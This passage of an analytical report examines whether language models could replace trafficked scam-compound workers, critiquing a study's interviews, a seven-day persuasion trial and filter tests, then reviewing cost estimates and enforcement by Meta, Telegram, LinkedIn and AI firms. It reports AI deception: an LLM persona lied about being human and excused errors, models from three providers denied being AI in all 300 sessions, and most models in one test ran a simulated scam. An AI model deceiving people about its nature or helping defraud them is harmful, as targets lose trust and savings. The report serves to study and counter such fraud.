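The paper's abstract presents the 87 percent as the share of "scam labor" that consists of tasks "readily susceptible to automation". The figure does not fully support that claim, for two reasons. First, it comes from one division at one site, and the researchers counted more than 500 suspected sites in the region. They have wider evidence for the division of labour, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers to senior staff, but not for the proportions. Second, the figure counts people by the stage they work on, whereas the claim is about tasks. Staff in the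 first two stages also register social media accounts, judge whether a target is rich enough to pursue, and sometimes appear on camera. A model that wrote every message would leave some of this work undone.

Much of scam workers' typing is routine. Survivors described being trained to give targets what managers called "emotional value" and then pasting replies from prepared scripts.

From late 2024 the interviewers asked about AI, and all 34 people they spoke to in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish the tone of a draft, translate, or suggest a reply to a target's messages, copying the text in and out by hand. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government would be watching. Fewer than 35 percent described anything more automatic, such as one worker using a model to answer several targets at once. One insider said that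 bots sent the greetings and people took over when somebody replied.

The interviews are good evidence that workers use LLMs as assistants. No interviewee described an LLM replacing a worker, or a compound that had automated trust-building from start to finish.

### The seven-day trial

To test whether an LLM could replace scam workers, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from one university's community and related networks. Four took part in a pilot, 32 entered the main trial and 22 finished it. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a university staff member and the other was an LLM. Both followed a week-long plan drawn from real scam playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. An ethics board approved the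 deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone at the end.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading app of a real scam. Of the 22 participants, ten installed it at the LLM's request (46 percent in the paper) and four at the person's (18 percent).

Participants also filled in questionnaires about each partner. They reported more overall trust in the LLM (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The LLM also scored higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its leads on reliability and on a scale of trust in online contacts were small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

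The most likely reason is attention. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the LLM and the rest to the person. They called the LLM a good listener, and one found its company "almost addictive". It made mistakes that could have exposed it, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but got away with them by claiming to be forgetful. One participant asked whether AI was writing the answers because they were so caring, but accepted the LLM's explanation that it was typing between work projects.

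### How much the trial can bear

The result on trust is fairly solid for such a small study, but the result on installing the app, which people quote far more often, is less reliable.

The researchers call the gap between ten and four installations significant but report no test of it. Every participant had both partners, so only those who installed exactly one app show which partner was more persuasive. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the LLM's, then six people installed only the LLM's app and nobody installed only the person's. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If no participant installed both, the split was ten to four, and the probability rises to about 18 percent. The paper doesn't report the overlap, so the evidence is somewhere between decent and weak.

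The apps also differed. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity app that its character claimed to have worked on, so installing it was a favour to a friend. Some people may also have preferred a productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have been an easy way to control for this.

The researchers attribute the ten withdrawals to "non-study reasons", but elsewhere they cite time commitment or interest, and a lack of interest in the chats is surely related to the study. Counting all ten as people who would have refused both apps still leaves the LLM ahead, at 31 percent against 13 percent. But those who stayed were presumably people who enjoy chatting to strangers for half an hour a day. Real scammers lose most of their targets at first contact, which the trial can't measure because it instructed participants to reply.

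According to the participants' instructions, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which matters more than the researchers acknowledge. Anyone who installed the app had good reason to think that a university, as well as a new friend, stood behind the request. This applied to both partners, so it doesn't explain the gap, but it makes either percentage a poor guide to how many people would move their savings on a stranger's advice.

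The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they would probably do better, which would narrow the LLM's lead. But Koorimannil had more than 100 conversations going at once in his Myanmar compound, and he can't have given each the attention that a university employee gave to a participant. If attention won people over, the LLM's lead over an overstretched captive worker could be wider.

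In the interviews, every insider asked about AI described workers using ChatGPT. A syndicate considering replacing its typists would therefore want to know whether an LLM alone does better than a captive worker using an LLM. The trial did not make that comparison, and nobody else has tested it.

#### Whether participants could tell

After the questionnaires, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 participants picked correctly. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, saying that participants had reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away.

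Hindsight may explain why participants felt sure, but it can't easily explain why they were right, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. They had noticed a difference between the two partners but had no reason to act on it until somebody told them to look. This is mildly encouraging for people who design warnings, though real targets have a harder task because they must judge one stranger with nobody to compare against.

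Asking a chat partner directly whether they are an AI doesn't help. The researchers set up models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, then asked each one plainly, in 100 separate sessions, whether it was an AI. None of them admitted it in any of the 300 sessions, although the providers had intended their models to answer this question honestly. An admission would settle the matter for the target of a scam, but a denial is not evidence that they are talking to a person.

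#### What has come since

The LLM partner in the trial ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for supporting tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released far stronger models. A newer model would probably hold a conversation at least as well, but it might refuse more often.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the trial by December 2026. The trial is evidence that one LLM did better than briefly trained university staff with 22 people, most of whom held degrees. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) nonetheless cites it as "direct empirical evidence" that generative AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply. Other recent experiments address different questions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) placed AI agents in group chats as teammates, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants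 Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used conversations of up to five minutes about the answer to a question.

An experiment that reversed the roles gives better support to part of the trial. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) used LLM-driven fake targets that waited for scammers to approach them on social media. Over seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system exchanged messages with 568 of them. Excluding the shortest exchanges, conversations averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days. The longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days.

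In most of the conversations, the scammer probed whether the target was genuine, and in a fifth of them the scammer asked for a selfie. So an LLM can keep up a persona for weeks with a suspicious stranger, which the seven-day trial could not establish. But people approved the sensitive steps and checked in after every ten messages from the scammer. The target's part is also easier to play, because a target only has to answer, while the scammer has to keep the other person interested and then bring up money.

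(Given what insiders said about ChatGPT, some of these conversations probably had a language model at both ends.)

### Why the filters missed the conversations

The third part of the study tested message-screening tools that companies offer to developers. Gressel and colleagues couldn't ethically send real targets' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues from scam playbooks. Three experts in these scams reviewed 40 percent of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, they also generated tax scams, scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid, and ordinary chats.

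| Share of 250 conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's headline detection rate for the romance-baiting dialogues is 0.0 percent, not 18.8 percent, because it counts only dialogues that a filter caught for the right reason. The researchers read the flagged conversations and found that every flag was for something irrelevant. In one, the filter had treated an affectionate line about the target's awkwardness as harassment.

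Llama Guard caught nearly all of the tax scams, which contain a threat and a demand for money, often in the same message. The first two stages of a romance-baiting scam contain neither, so the filter had nothing similar to detect. A message asking a widower whether he has eaten could just as easily come from his daughter. Each message looks harmless on its own, and the tools checked them one at a time. The dialogues also stopped before extraction, the only part that would have looked like fraud.

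The other two columns, for OpenAI's and Google's tools, are weaker evidence about romance scams than they seem. Those tools check mainly for abusive or harmful language, not fraud, which is why they also missed every tax scam. Of the three tools, only Llama Guard provided much of a test of romance scam detection.

OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and one of the ordinary chats. Although it flagged them for the wrong reasons, the flags would have worked fairly well for an investigator who used them only to decide which conversations to read. They would probably be less useful outside the laboratory, since real couples also tease each other. The researchers did not include any genuine romances for comparison.

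They recommend software that monitors whole conversations for telltale patterns, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investments. The division of work in compounds makes this difficult. Low-level workers, or the model that replaces them, would hand the target to a senior scammer before money came up, so the model provider would see only what looked like a friendship.

### What a captive costs and what a model costs

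Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that the main obstacle to replacing scam workers with LLMs was cost, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model through an API. This would explain why compounds still hold people even if an LLM can write the messages without filters noticing. We can roughly check whether the cost difference still holds.

In *The Business of Exploitation*, written for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva, Amerhauser and Thill (2025) collected figures on what scam compounds spend on workers. Workers who receive a wage reportedly get $300 to $700 a month. Compounds in Cambodia sell workers to one another for $1,000 to $15,000 each, depending on skills and how short of labour the buyers are, and in Myanmar the price goes up to $10,000. Compounds also pay for food, rent, electricity,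 guards and bribes. A Vietnamese trafficking victim alleged that one compound's manager paid the local police $30,000 a month, which would add $100 per worker in a compound of 300.

A model replacing a worker who sends 1,000 messages a day, about one a minute over a 16-hour shift, would have to write 30,000 messages a month. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Before each reply, the model has to process the persona's story and the recent conversation again. If that takes 4,000 tokens and each reply takes 100, the model would read 120 million tokens and write 3 million a month.

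At the cheap end, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written outside peak hours, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). At the expensive end, Anthropic's strongest public model costs $8 and $40, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Monthly cost of 30,000 messages | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Captive: purchase price spread over a year | $83 | $1,250 |
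| Captive: wages | $0 | $700 |
| Captive: total before food, rent, guards and bribes | $83 | $1,950 |
| Model: total before the staff to run it | $20 | $1,080 |

On these figures, the cheap model costs less than a captive's food, even at peak prices, which are twice the normal rate. The expensive model costs more than many captives, although discounts for text it has already processed could cut its cost to a few hundred dollars. Small talk, such as chatting about the weather, also doesn't require the strongest model.

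The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, but two measurements suggest that it is about the right size. Spokoyny and colleagues report that their fake targets cost $72.61 a month and sent roughly 6,500 messages in that time, so 30,000 messages would cost about $335. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten current models run a small delivery-fee scam against buyers that were also models. Most of the ten complied, and the 1,200 short conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per simulated payment. Squire stresses that the experiment did not measure how often people would pay. The models that cost under half a cent per payment included an American one, so the managers' ban on Chinese models wouldn't have forced them to pay top prices.

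The insiders' claim therefore looks out of date for typing messages, if it was ever right. They may have meant that as long as a person has to copy each message in and out, paying for a model through an API adds to the cost of that person, while an ordinary ChatGPT account does the job for little or nothing. Captives can also bring in money apart from their scam work, through debts, resale or ransom, and if a compound recovers more than it paid for a captive, it gets his labour free.

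The money brought in from targets probably matters more to operators than the cost of labour. The Bangladeshi survivor's contract to make $200,000 in 18 months works out at about $11,000 a month. He may never have come near that, but it indicates the scale of what operators expect. If a model saved them $500 a month on a worker but brought in 5 percent less, they would lose $550 in revenue. A small difference in performance would outweigh the entire saving on labour, so it matters a lot that the trial was small and did not test captives using ChatGPT.

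### Whether automation would mean fewer captives

Neal Jetton of INTERPOL expects AI to eventually reduce the number of people scam syndicates bring in, though he had seen no fall by early 2026. He told Bloomberg that moving people through one country into another and bribing officials on the way takes a lot of work, and that AI would let syndicates do less of it. He thinks scam operators will still need recruiters, coordinators, engineers and people to handle the money, but fewer "worker bees".

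Ari Redbord, head of policy at TRM Labs, went further. He told the Associated Press that he foresees a world that may not need human scammers at all, with up to millions of software agents working around the clock. He gave no date, and his company sells tools for fighting such crime. Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that LLMs may eventually take over the later steps of the scam too. The paper, however, predicts that people will keep handling extraction, because it is short, it brings in the money, and a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

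In July 2026 the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into scam centres, according to The Straits Times. This was at least a year and a half after insiders began telling Gressel's team that everyone used ChatGPT. Reports can rise because more people get out and ask for help, and trafficking might have risen faster still without AI. But the reported rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs are already replacing captive workers in large numbers.

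There is a good economic reason why language models might not replace scam workers. In the Myanmar division, about 261 people make first contact and build trust, and 39 do everything else. If ChatGPT let each of the 261 handle twice as many targets, the boss could keep 131 and sell the others, or keep them all and reach twice as many targets. He would keep them all as long as each worker still brought in more than he cost. If a captive costs at most about $2,000 a month, plus food and a bed, and brings in around $11,000, he would still be worth holding even after his takings fell by three-quarters.

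So a typing assistant could increase trafficking, as the OSCE and the Bali Process office argued deepfakes could. The effect would reverse if the model did so well on its own that adding a person gained almost nothing, or if a compound ran short of something else, such as targets who reply or senior staff to take the handovers. Twice as many targets ready to invest would be far more than those 39 people could handle.

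AI also changes whom scam operations can usefully exploit. Translation software lets them use workers who share no language with their targets, and video calls have created a demand for people to appear on camera. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes adverts for "AI models", people who use face-swapping software and make around a hundred video calls a day. Moses Ngeth, the Cambodian analyst who collects scam job adverts, told Le that the night-shift modelling job in Pakistan fits a familiar pattern of adverts for attractive women to work in romance scams. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories".

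It is unclear whether these women are captives. Someone earning $4,000 a month may be a willing fraudster, and a compound that replaced its typists with software and a few well-paid performers would hold fewer people against their will. Human Trafficking Search's *Women directly in the sites of cyber-slavery traffickers thanks to AI* takes the more pessimistic view that better technology has led traffickers to target women more, but it relies on experts' impressions. Yearly counts of the women among the survivors whom aid agencies help return home would begin to settle the question.

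Even real automation might not free the people held in scam compounds. Captors could still demand a ransom from a worker's family, and the operators of a nearby compound may still want him. Having fewer captives wouldn't mean fewer scams either. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure on compounds to push syndicates towards software, which needs no dormitory and leaves much less for a raid to find. Targets would lose just as much money to automated scams.

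If language models were replacing scam workers, the prices compounds pay for captives would probably change before victim counts did. Compounds should pay less for workers with no special skill, but about as much as before for people who can conduct a convincing video call in good English. Survivors often know what they were sold for. The prices that Amerhauser and Thill gathered in 2024 were lower than the $5,000 to $30,000 that survivors later reported to the OSCE. The two sets come from different people and places, so they don't establish that prices rose, and a crackdown that made workers scarce would also raise prices. Still, the prices don't suggest that compounds are about to replace these workers.

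## What messaging, social and job platforms have detected and removed

Scam groups need accounts to send messages from, whether a captive or a language model writes them. Platforms can close those accounts without knowing who or what wrote the messages. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025).

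The announcement described one case in detail, evidently the operation that OpenAI calls Wrong Number, since it involved the same paid likes and scooter-rental scheme. Meta went further than OpenAI by linking it to a scam centre in Cambodia, but did not say whether the workers were free to leave. A target received a text written with ChatGPT, followed a link to a WhatsApp chat, moved to Telegram, liked videos on TikTok, and was then asked for a deposit in cryptocurrency. Meta thinks scammers move people between platforms so that no single company sees much of the scam. OpenAI could read the translations, for instance, while TikTok saw only likes. Companies can make up for this by passing each other leads, as WhatsApp did in the Poipet case.

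### How WhatsApp finds scammers without reading their messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's phones can read them. It therefore cannot scan every chat with the kind of content filter that Gressel and colleagues tested, and relies largely on account behaviour instead. The signals listed in Meta's *Scam Protection Center* include users' blocks and reports, and patterns typical of fake accounts and bulk messaging.

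If someone registers a number on Monday, messages 400 strangers on Tuesday, and 60 of them block the account, WhatsApp has good reason to ban it regardless of what the messages contained. If one of the 60 also reports the chat, WhatsApp receives the chat's most recent messages and can read them.

Platforms can also use phone numbers to identify accounts to remove. In November 2026, Meta closed 176,000 WhatsApp accounts in Pakistan at the telecoms regulator's request, according to Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026). The accounts ran on numbers that phone companies had deactivated or given to someone else.

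Generative AI does little to hide any of this. A language model can vary every opening message, which would defeat a filter that looks for repeated text, but the scammer still has to write to hundreds of strangers. AI might help scammers a little if politer messages lead fewer people to block them.

Scams are hardest to detect while the scammer is building trust, because a worker who messages one person every morning looks like a friend. First contact is easier to spot, but scammers can make it on a dating app or by text message, then move to WhatsApp once the target is willing to talk. In 2025 WhatsApp was exploring a warning for that moment, with extra information about anyone who isn't in the user's contacts. It had also begun showing a safety notice when a stranger adds someone to an unfamiliar group. These measures don't require access to messages, but Meta gave no figures for how many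 people heed them.

### What the removal totals leave out

Meta's later totals are hard to compare. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports nearly 12 million scam-centre accounts removed across its three apps in the first half of 2025, but its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives only 10.9 million for the whole year. The lower figure probably excludes WhatsApp, since The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* describes it as covering only Facebook and Instagram. In that case, Meta would have removed about 5 million accounts from those two apps in the first half of 2025 and nearly 6 million in the second, a fairly steady rate.

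The totals for adverts changed much more. Meta removed 159 million scam adverts in 2025, about 13 million a month. It had removed 65 million "so far" in 2026 when it briefed reporters in September, according to *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026). That is 7 to 11 million a month, depending on whether the count ran to September or to June. A fall in removals could be good or bad news, as the following invented figures show.

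| | Scam adverts placed | Removed | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 million | 160 million | 40 million |
| Second year, if scammers give up | 90 million | 80 million | 10 million |
| Second year, if Meta misses more | 200 million | 80 million | 120 million |

Meta also reports that it took down 92 percent of the adverts it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them, and 94 percent in 2026. These percentages leave out any advert that Meta missed and nobody reported. They would also fall if Meta acted on more user reports. For example, if Meta finds and removes 92 scam adverts by itself, and removes 8 of the 40 others that users report, its score is 92 percent. If it removes all 40, its score is about 70 percent.

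A better measure would be the estimated share of what people see that is a scam. Meta already makes such estimates for other content, such as graphic violence, which it put at 0.15 to 0.16 percent of what people viewed on Facebook in late 2025. For scams, Meta reported only removals in its March 2026 summary and promised fuller data.

The number of accounts removed also depends on how easily scammers replace them. If all 6.8 million banned WhatsApp accounts had belonged to OHCHR's estimated 300,000 compound workers, each worker would have lost about 23 in six months, or nearly one a week. Koorimannil, the captive who posed as Ella, used dozens of profiles at once. His bosses would have needed a new phone number to replace a spare, but they could have lost weeks of work if the banned account was one on which a target was about to invest. Meta stresses that it caught accounts before scam centres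 could use them. This protects targets, but accounts with no conversations are also the easiest to replace.

Scammers probably find aged Facebook pages harder to replace than new ones, which they can make in a day. Sun reports that Meta acted against 3.64 million "shell pages" in July 2026, after Singapore's police had flagged them as an emerging threat. Syndicates had created the pages and left them empty so that they would no longer trigger the checks on new accounts when later used for scams. If removals like this hurt syndicates, the black-market price of old accounts should rise. Cryptocurrency-tracing firms already follow payments to account sellers and may be able to check this.

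Figures from the Singapore partnership also give a rough idea of how much Meta's own systems miss. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted against more than 113,000 scam-linked accounts and pages. One of its managers said Meta found four more for each one police flagged, so police seem to have flagged roughly 22,000 that were still active on Meta's apps.

Few of the removals concern recruitment. In December 2025, an operation with Thai police removed more than 59,000 Facebook pages and accounts linked to money laundering and illegal recruitment schemes, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams*, but the figure isn't split between the two. Operations with police are growing. *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown*, from Meta (2026), describes an October operation in which 15 technology companies and police from ten countries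 targeted West African networks. But in its report on investigations in the first half of the year, Meta (2026) acknowledges that disruption usually moves threats elsewhere and rarely ends them, and that it had seen signs of scam compounds reappearing in new jurisdictions.

### Reuters and the internal documents

Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz obtained internal Meta documents that contain some of the missing estimates. His November 2025 story and three December follow-ups appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. The scam share is smaller, because the total includes adverts for illegal gambling and banned medical products. In another document, Meta put its annual revenue from "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear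 signs of fraud, at about $7 billion, and in a third it estimated that users saw 15 billion of these adverts a day.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view and called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. This may mean there were fewer scam adverts, but users may also have stopped reporting them because nothing happened when they did. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96 percent of users' valid reports about scammers who had messaged them.

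#### The 95 percent threshold

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95 percent or higher. If those systems accurately scored 1,000 advertisers at 90 percent each, about 900 would be fraudsters who could keep advertising.

Choosing a 95 percent threshold means treating one wrongful ban as being as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. Any threshold will lead to some mistakes, and a wrongful ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers. But 95 percent is hard to defend when the fraudsters are taking people's savings, especially since Meta could suspend a suspect advertiser and ask for proof of identity instead of banning it.

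Meta's middle option was to charge suspected fraudsters more for adverts. Stone said testing showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in advertising revenue. Higher prices should deter scams with thin margins, but they should do much less to deter a romance-baiting scam that may take somebody's life savings.

Reuters also reported that the enforcement team was not allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

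For fake job adverts, Meta's rules may matter more than its ability to detect scams. In 2024 Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23 percent broke its policies. The rest included job adverts from entities posing as major technology companies. Better detection would not have removed those adverts, because Meta had already seen them and decided that they could stay.

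#### Evidence that enforcement worked

According to the documents, Meta calculated in 2024 that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, gambling and other banned content. It set up a special team, and the share fell to 9 percent by the end of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to 16 percent.

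This is better evidence than any removal total because it measures what was still getting through. It isn't a clean test, since Meta changed several things at once and the measure depends on Meta recognising banned adverts. But the share fell when the effort began and rose after it ended, as it would if enforcement were effective. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

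Horwitz then tested the system himself by placing adverts that promised a return of 10 percent a week, using accounts rented through agencies. The adverts reached more than 20,000 people, and one person who responded had been up all night looking for work. Meta's advertising software offered ten AI-generated variants with new pictures of people and new text, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He turned them down, but a scammer with no writing or design skills could have accepted them and let the software test which version worked best.

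Meta told The Record that it wants verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification cut scam adverts by up to 29 percent, although Meta's system then showed some of the blocked adverts more often in other countries. Horwitz rented an account from someone who had passed an identity check, and fraudsters can do the same. Consultants whom Meta hired also found that Chinese advertisers were using AI to forge documents.

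Compounds also use Meta's apps without buying ads, through fake profiles, wrong-number messages and posts in job groups. Meta estimated that its users encountered 22 billion such unpaid scam attempts a day. Verifying advertisers wouldn't have protected the Bangladeshi engineer, who found his job through a Facebook group.

Meta's response to scrutiny has made its progress harder for outsiders to check. When Japanese officials were using its public Ad Library to look for scams, Meta's staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious adverts they found. Stone said this was not misleading because it also removed the adverts from the platform, but the officials' searches no longer gave them a fair sample.

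Companies would find it harder to make figures on losses by platform look better than they are. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment-scam losses in 2023. If regulators calculated that share the same way and published it every year, it would be a reasonable test of whether Meta was improving relative to other companies.

### Telegram's marketplaces

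Compounds also use Telegram to buy what they need. On Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace later renamed Haowang, merchants sold money laundering services, stolen data and scam software. The "guarantee" was that the operator held the buyer's payment until the seller delivered, which matters when neither side can go to court. The marketplace belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. RUSI, a British security think tank, says the group has close links to the country's ruling family.

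In May 2025, the US Treasury began cutting Huione Group off as a money-laundering concern. Shortly afterwards, Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to Huione's marketplace, and Huione announced it was closing. Telegram said it always removes scamming and money laundering when it discovers them, which is hard to accept given the size of the marketplace on its service. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, notes that the tracing firm Elliptic and the magazine Wired both claimed credit for prompting the bans. The Treasury's action, Elliptic's research and Wired's questions came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

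Telegram also closed accounts belonging to Xinbi Guarantee, Huione's main rival. Together, the two marketplaces had processed more than $35 billion, according to The Block's *World's largest illicit online marketplace Haowang shuts down after Telegram intervention*, and Elliptic was still tracking more than 30 similar platforms.

Much of the trade moved to other marketplaces. Huione had bought 30 percent of one, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, and it encouraged its merchants to go there. RUSI considers the closure closer to a rebranding. Lawfare reports that Tudou's user numbers rose by 30 percent. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson told The Hacker News for *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) that Xinbi had recovered and grown, and that Telegram was no longer acting against such markets.

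Tudou closed its Telegram groups in January 2026. The most likely cause this time was pressure from governments, since the closure followed US and British sanctions on the scam industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* puts Tudou's total transactions since 2023 at $12 billion. Tudou's gambling business continued, and Robinson could not tell whether the company was shutting down or only leaving the fraud trade.

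The closures could still have hurt merchants, since those who move have to win customers' trust again and may lose money held by the old marketplace. But buyers of AI tools had many other places to buy them. The Hacker News cites a Chainalysis finding that vendors of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, and that AI vendors' revenue had grown by 1,900 percent a year since 2021. At that rate, revenue would multiply by 20 every year, or by 8,000 over three years. Even if AI vendors had received the whole $375.9 million in 2024, they would have received only about $47,000 in 2021. Either the market barely existed then, or 1,900 percent is the total growth over the period.

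Job adverts for compounds continued on Telegram after both marketplaces had closed. Le found the night-shift modelling advert in late October 2026, nine months after Tudou closed its groups. Moses Ngeth could count the adverts in his Telegram collection by month to see whether they dipped in May 2025 or January 2026. A dip would suggest that recruiters depended on the marketplaces. If there was no dip, recruiters probably need only a public channel and a phone number, which closing a marketplace would not remove.

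### LinkedIn and the man who hunts fake listings

LinkedIn told reporters that it stopped almost 90 million fake accounts between July and December 2025 before other users could see them. Like Meta's totals, this figure excludes the accounts that got through. Jay Jones, an American copywriter who lost his job in December 2023 and nearly fell for fraudulent CV writers, has since spent his time looking for such accounts.

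Jones says he has helped remove nearly 60,000 fake job listings, most of them from LinkedIn, according to TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal story from September. He has also flagged about 7,000 profiles. In his earlier first-person account, *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed*, Jones gave 53,000 fake jobs and 7,000 fake profiles. Those add up to 60,000, so either his count of listings grew during 2026 or someone added the profiles to the listings.

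The number comes from Jones himself, who now works as a consultant on impersonation and so benefits from a large one. It averages about 60 listings a day for nearly three years, more than one person could investigate individually, so he must have been reporting them in batches. That is plausible because scammers create them in batches. For example, he found several accounts under the name Linda Anthony, with the same photograph, similar job titles and web addresses that followed one pattern. The listings were removed, which gives some support to his judgement, but a site may also remove a listing because it is out of date or copied from elsewhere.

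Some listings that lead nowhere are "ghost jobs" rather than frauds. Real employers post them without intending to hire, which wastes applicants' time but doesn't take their money. WSOC TV's *Investigator identifies and removes 60,000 fake LinkedIn job postings* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to one in five online job adverts are ghost jobs.

Jones's clearest evidence is of scammers taking over verified profiles whose owners passed an identity check and then stopped using them. The scammers rewrite the work history so that the owner appears to recruit for a real company. A verification badge shows that somebody once proved their identity, but someone else may be using the account now. Several of these profiles listed Argenta Talent Acquisition, a Colorado recruiting firm, as the employer, and one belonged to a dentist in Chile.

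Argenta's chief executive hired Jones to get the accounts off the company's page. LinkedIn accepted the reports but gave the accounts 14 days to correct their details or appeal, which it said helps to fix honest mistakes. A scammer can finish a task scam in that time, and some compound recruiters want applicants on a plane within days. LinkedIn could hide the link to the employer while it waits for an answer. That would remove the main thing that makes a scammer's profile convincing and do little harm to honest users.

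### Detecting fake adverts when AI can write them

According to Jones, scammers now use AI to tailor their pitches to an applicant's career history. A detector trained on older frauds may therefore look for the wrong signs. One widely used collection, the Employment Scam Aegean Dataset, contains 17,880 adverts, of which 866 are fraudulent. They date from 2012 to 2014, so none was written with ChatGPT. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a program that labelled every advert in the set genuine would be right 95 percent of the time and catch no fraud. The useful measures are the share of frauds caught and the number of genuine adverts flagged by mistake.

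Honest employers also use language models to write adverts, so recognising AI writing would not be enough to identify scams. Platforms would do better to look for what the scammer needs the applicant to do. In LinkedIn's data from January 2026, the overwhelming majority of reported scam messages try to move the conversation to a private messaging app, usually in the first exchange, according to Help Net Security's *LinkedIn job scams push most pros to verify roles before applying*. A better-written message would still contain that request. The data cover only messages that people recognised and reported, so they may miss scammers who wait a week before suggesting WhatsApp.

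LinkedIn or Meta could use adverts they have already removed to measure how much AI writing hurts detection. They would have a language model rewrite each fraudulent advert without changing the job's terms, then count how many their systems still catch. A large drop would mean the systems had been relying on clumsy wording.

Applicants face the same difficulty. *Job scams*, from the British consumer group Which?, advises them to insist on a formal interview, by video if it is remote, and to check the employer in the official company register, but warns that scammers sometimes register fake companies. Video interviews also offer limited protection, because some people whom traffickers sent to scam compounds had first sat through four online interviews. Which? also suggests contacting the company through the details on its own website, which is stronger protection, at least when the scammer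 is impersonating a real employer. Someone approached by one of the false Argenta recruiters could have called the firm to check.

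## What OpenAI and Anthropic have detected and banned

OpenAI and Anthropic can usually read what scammers type into ChatGPT and Claude, whereas WhatsApp cannot read most of the messages scammers send through it. Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports on scam groups they banned, including the task scammers, the fake hiring managers in Eastern Europe and the Poipet network. The other cases involve romance, investment and "recovery" scams. In one of the latest, Claude held most of the conversations without a person typing.

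### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and using a real person's face or voice without consent in ways that could mislead people. They don't name human trafficking, but a general ban on illicit activities covers it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names trafficking, along with scams, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) and forged documents. It also forbids using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human, so an automated romance scam breaks the policy before anyone asks for money. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* covers frauds and scams, and Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations.

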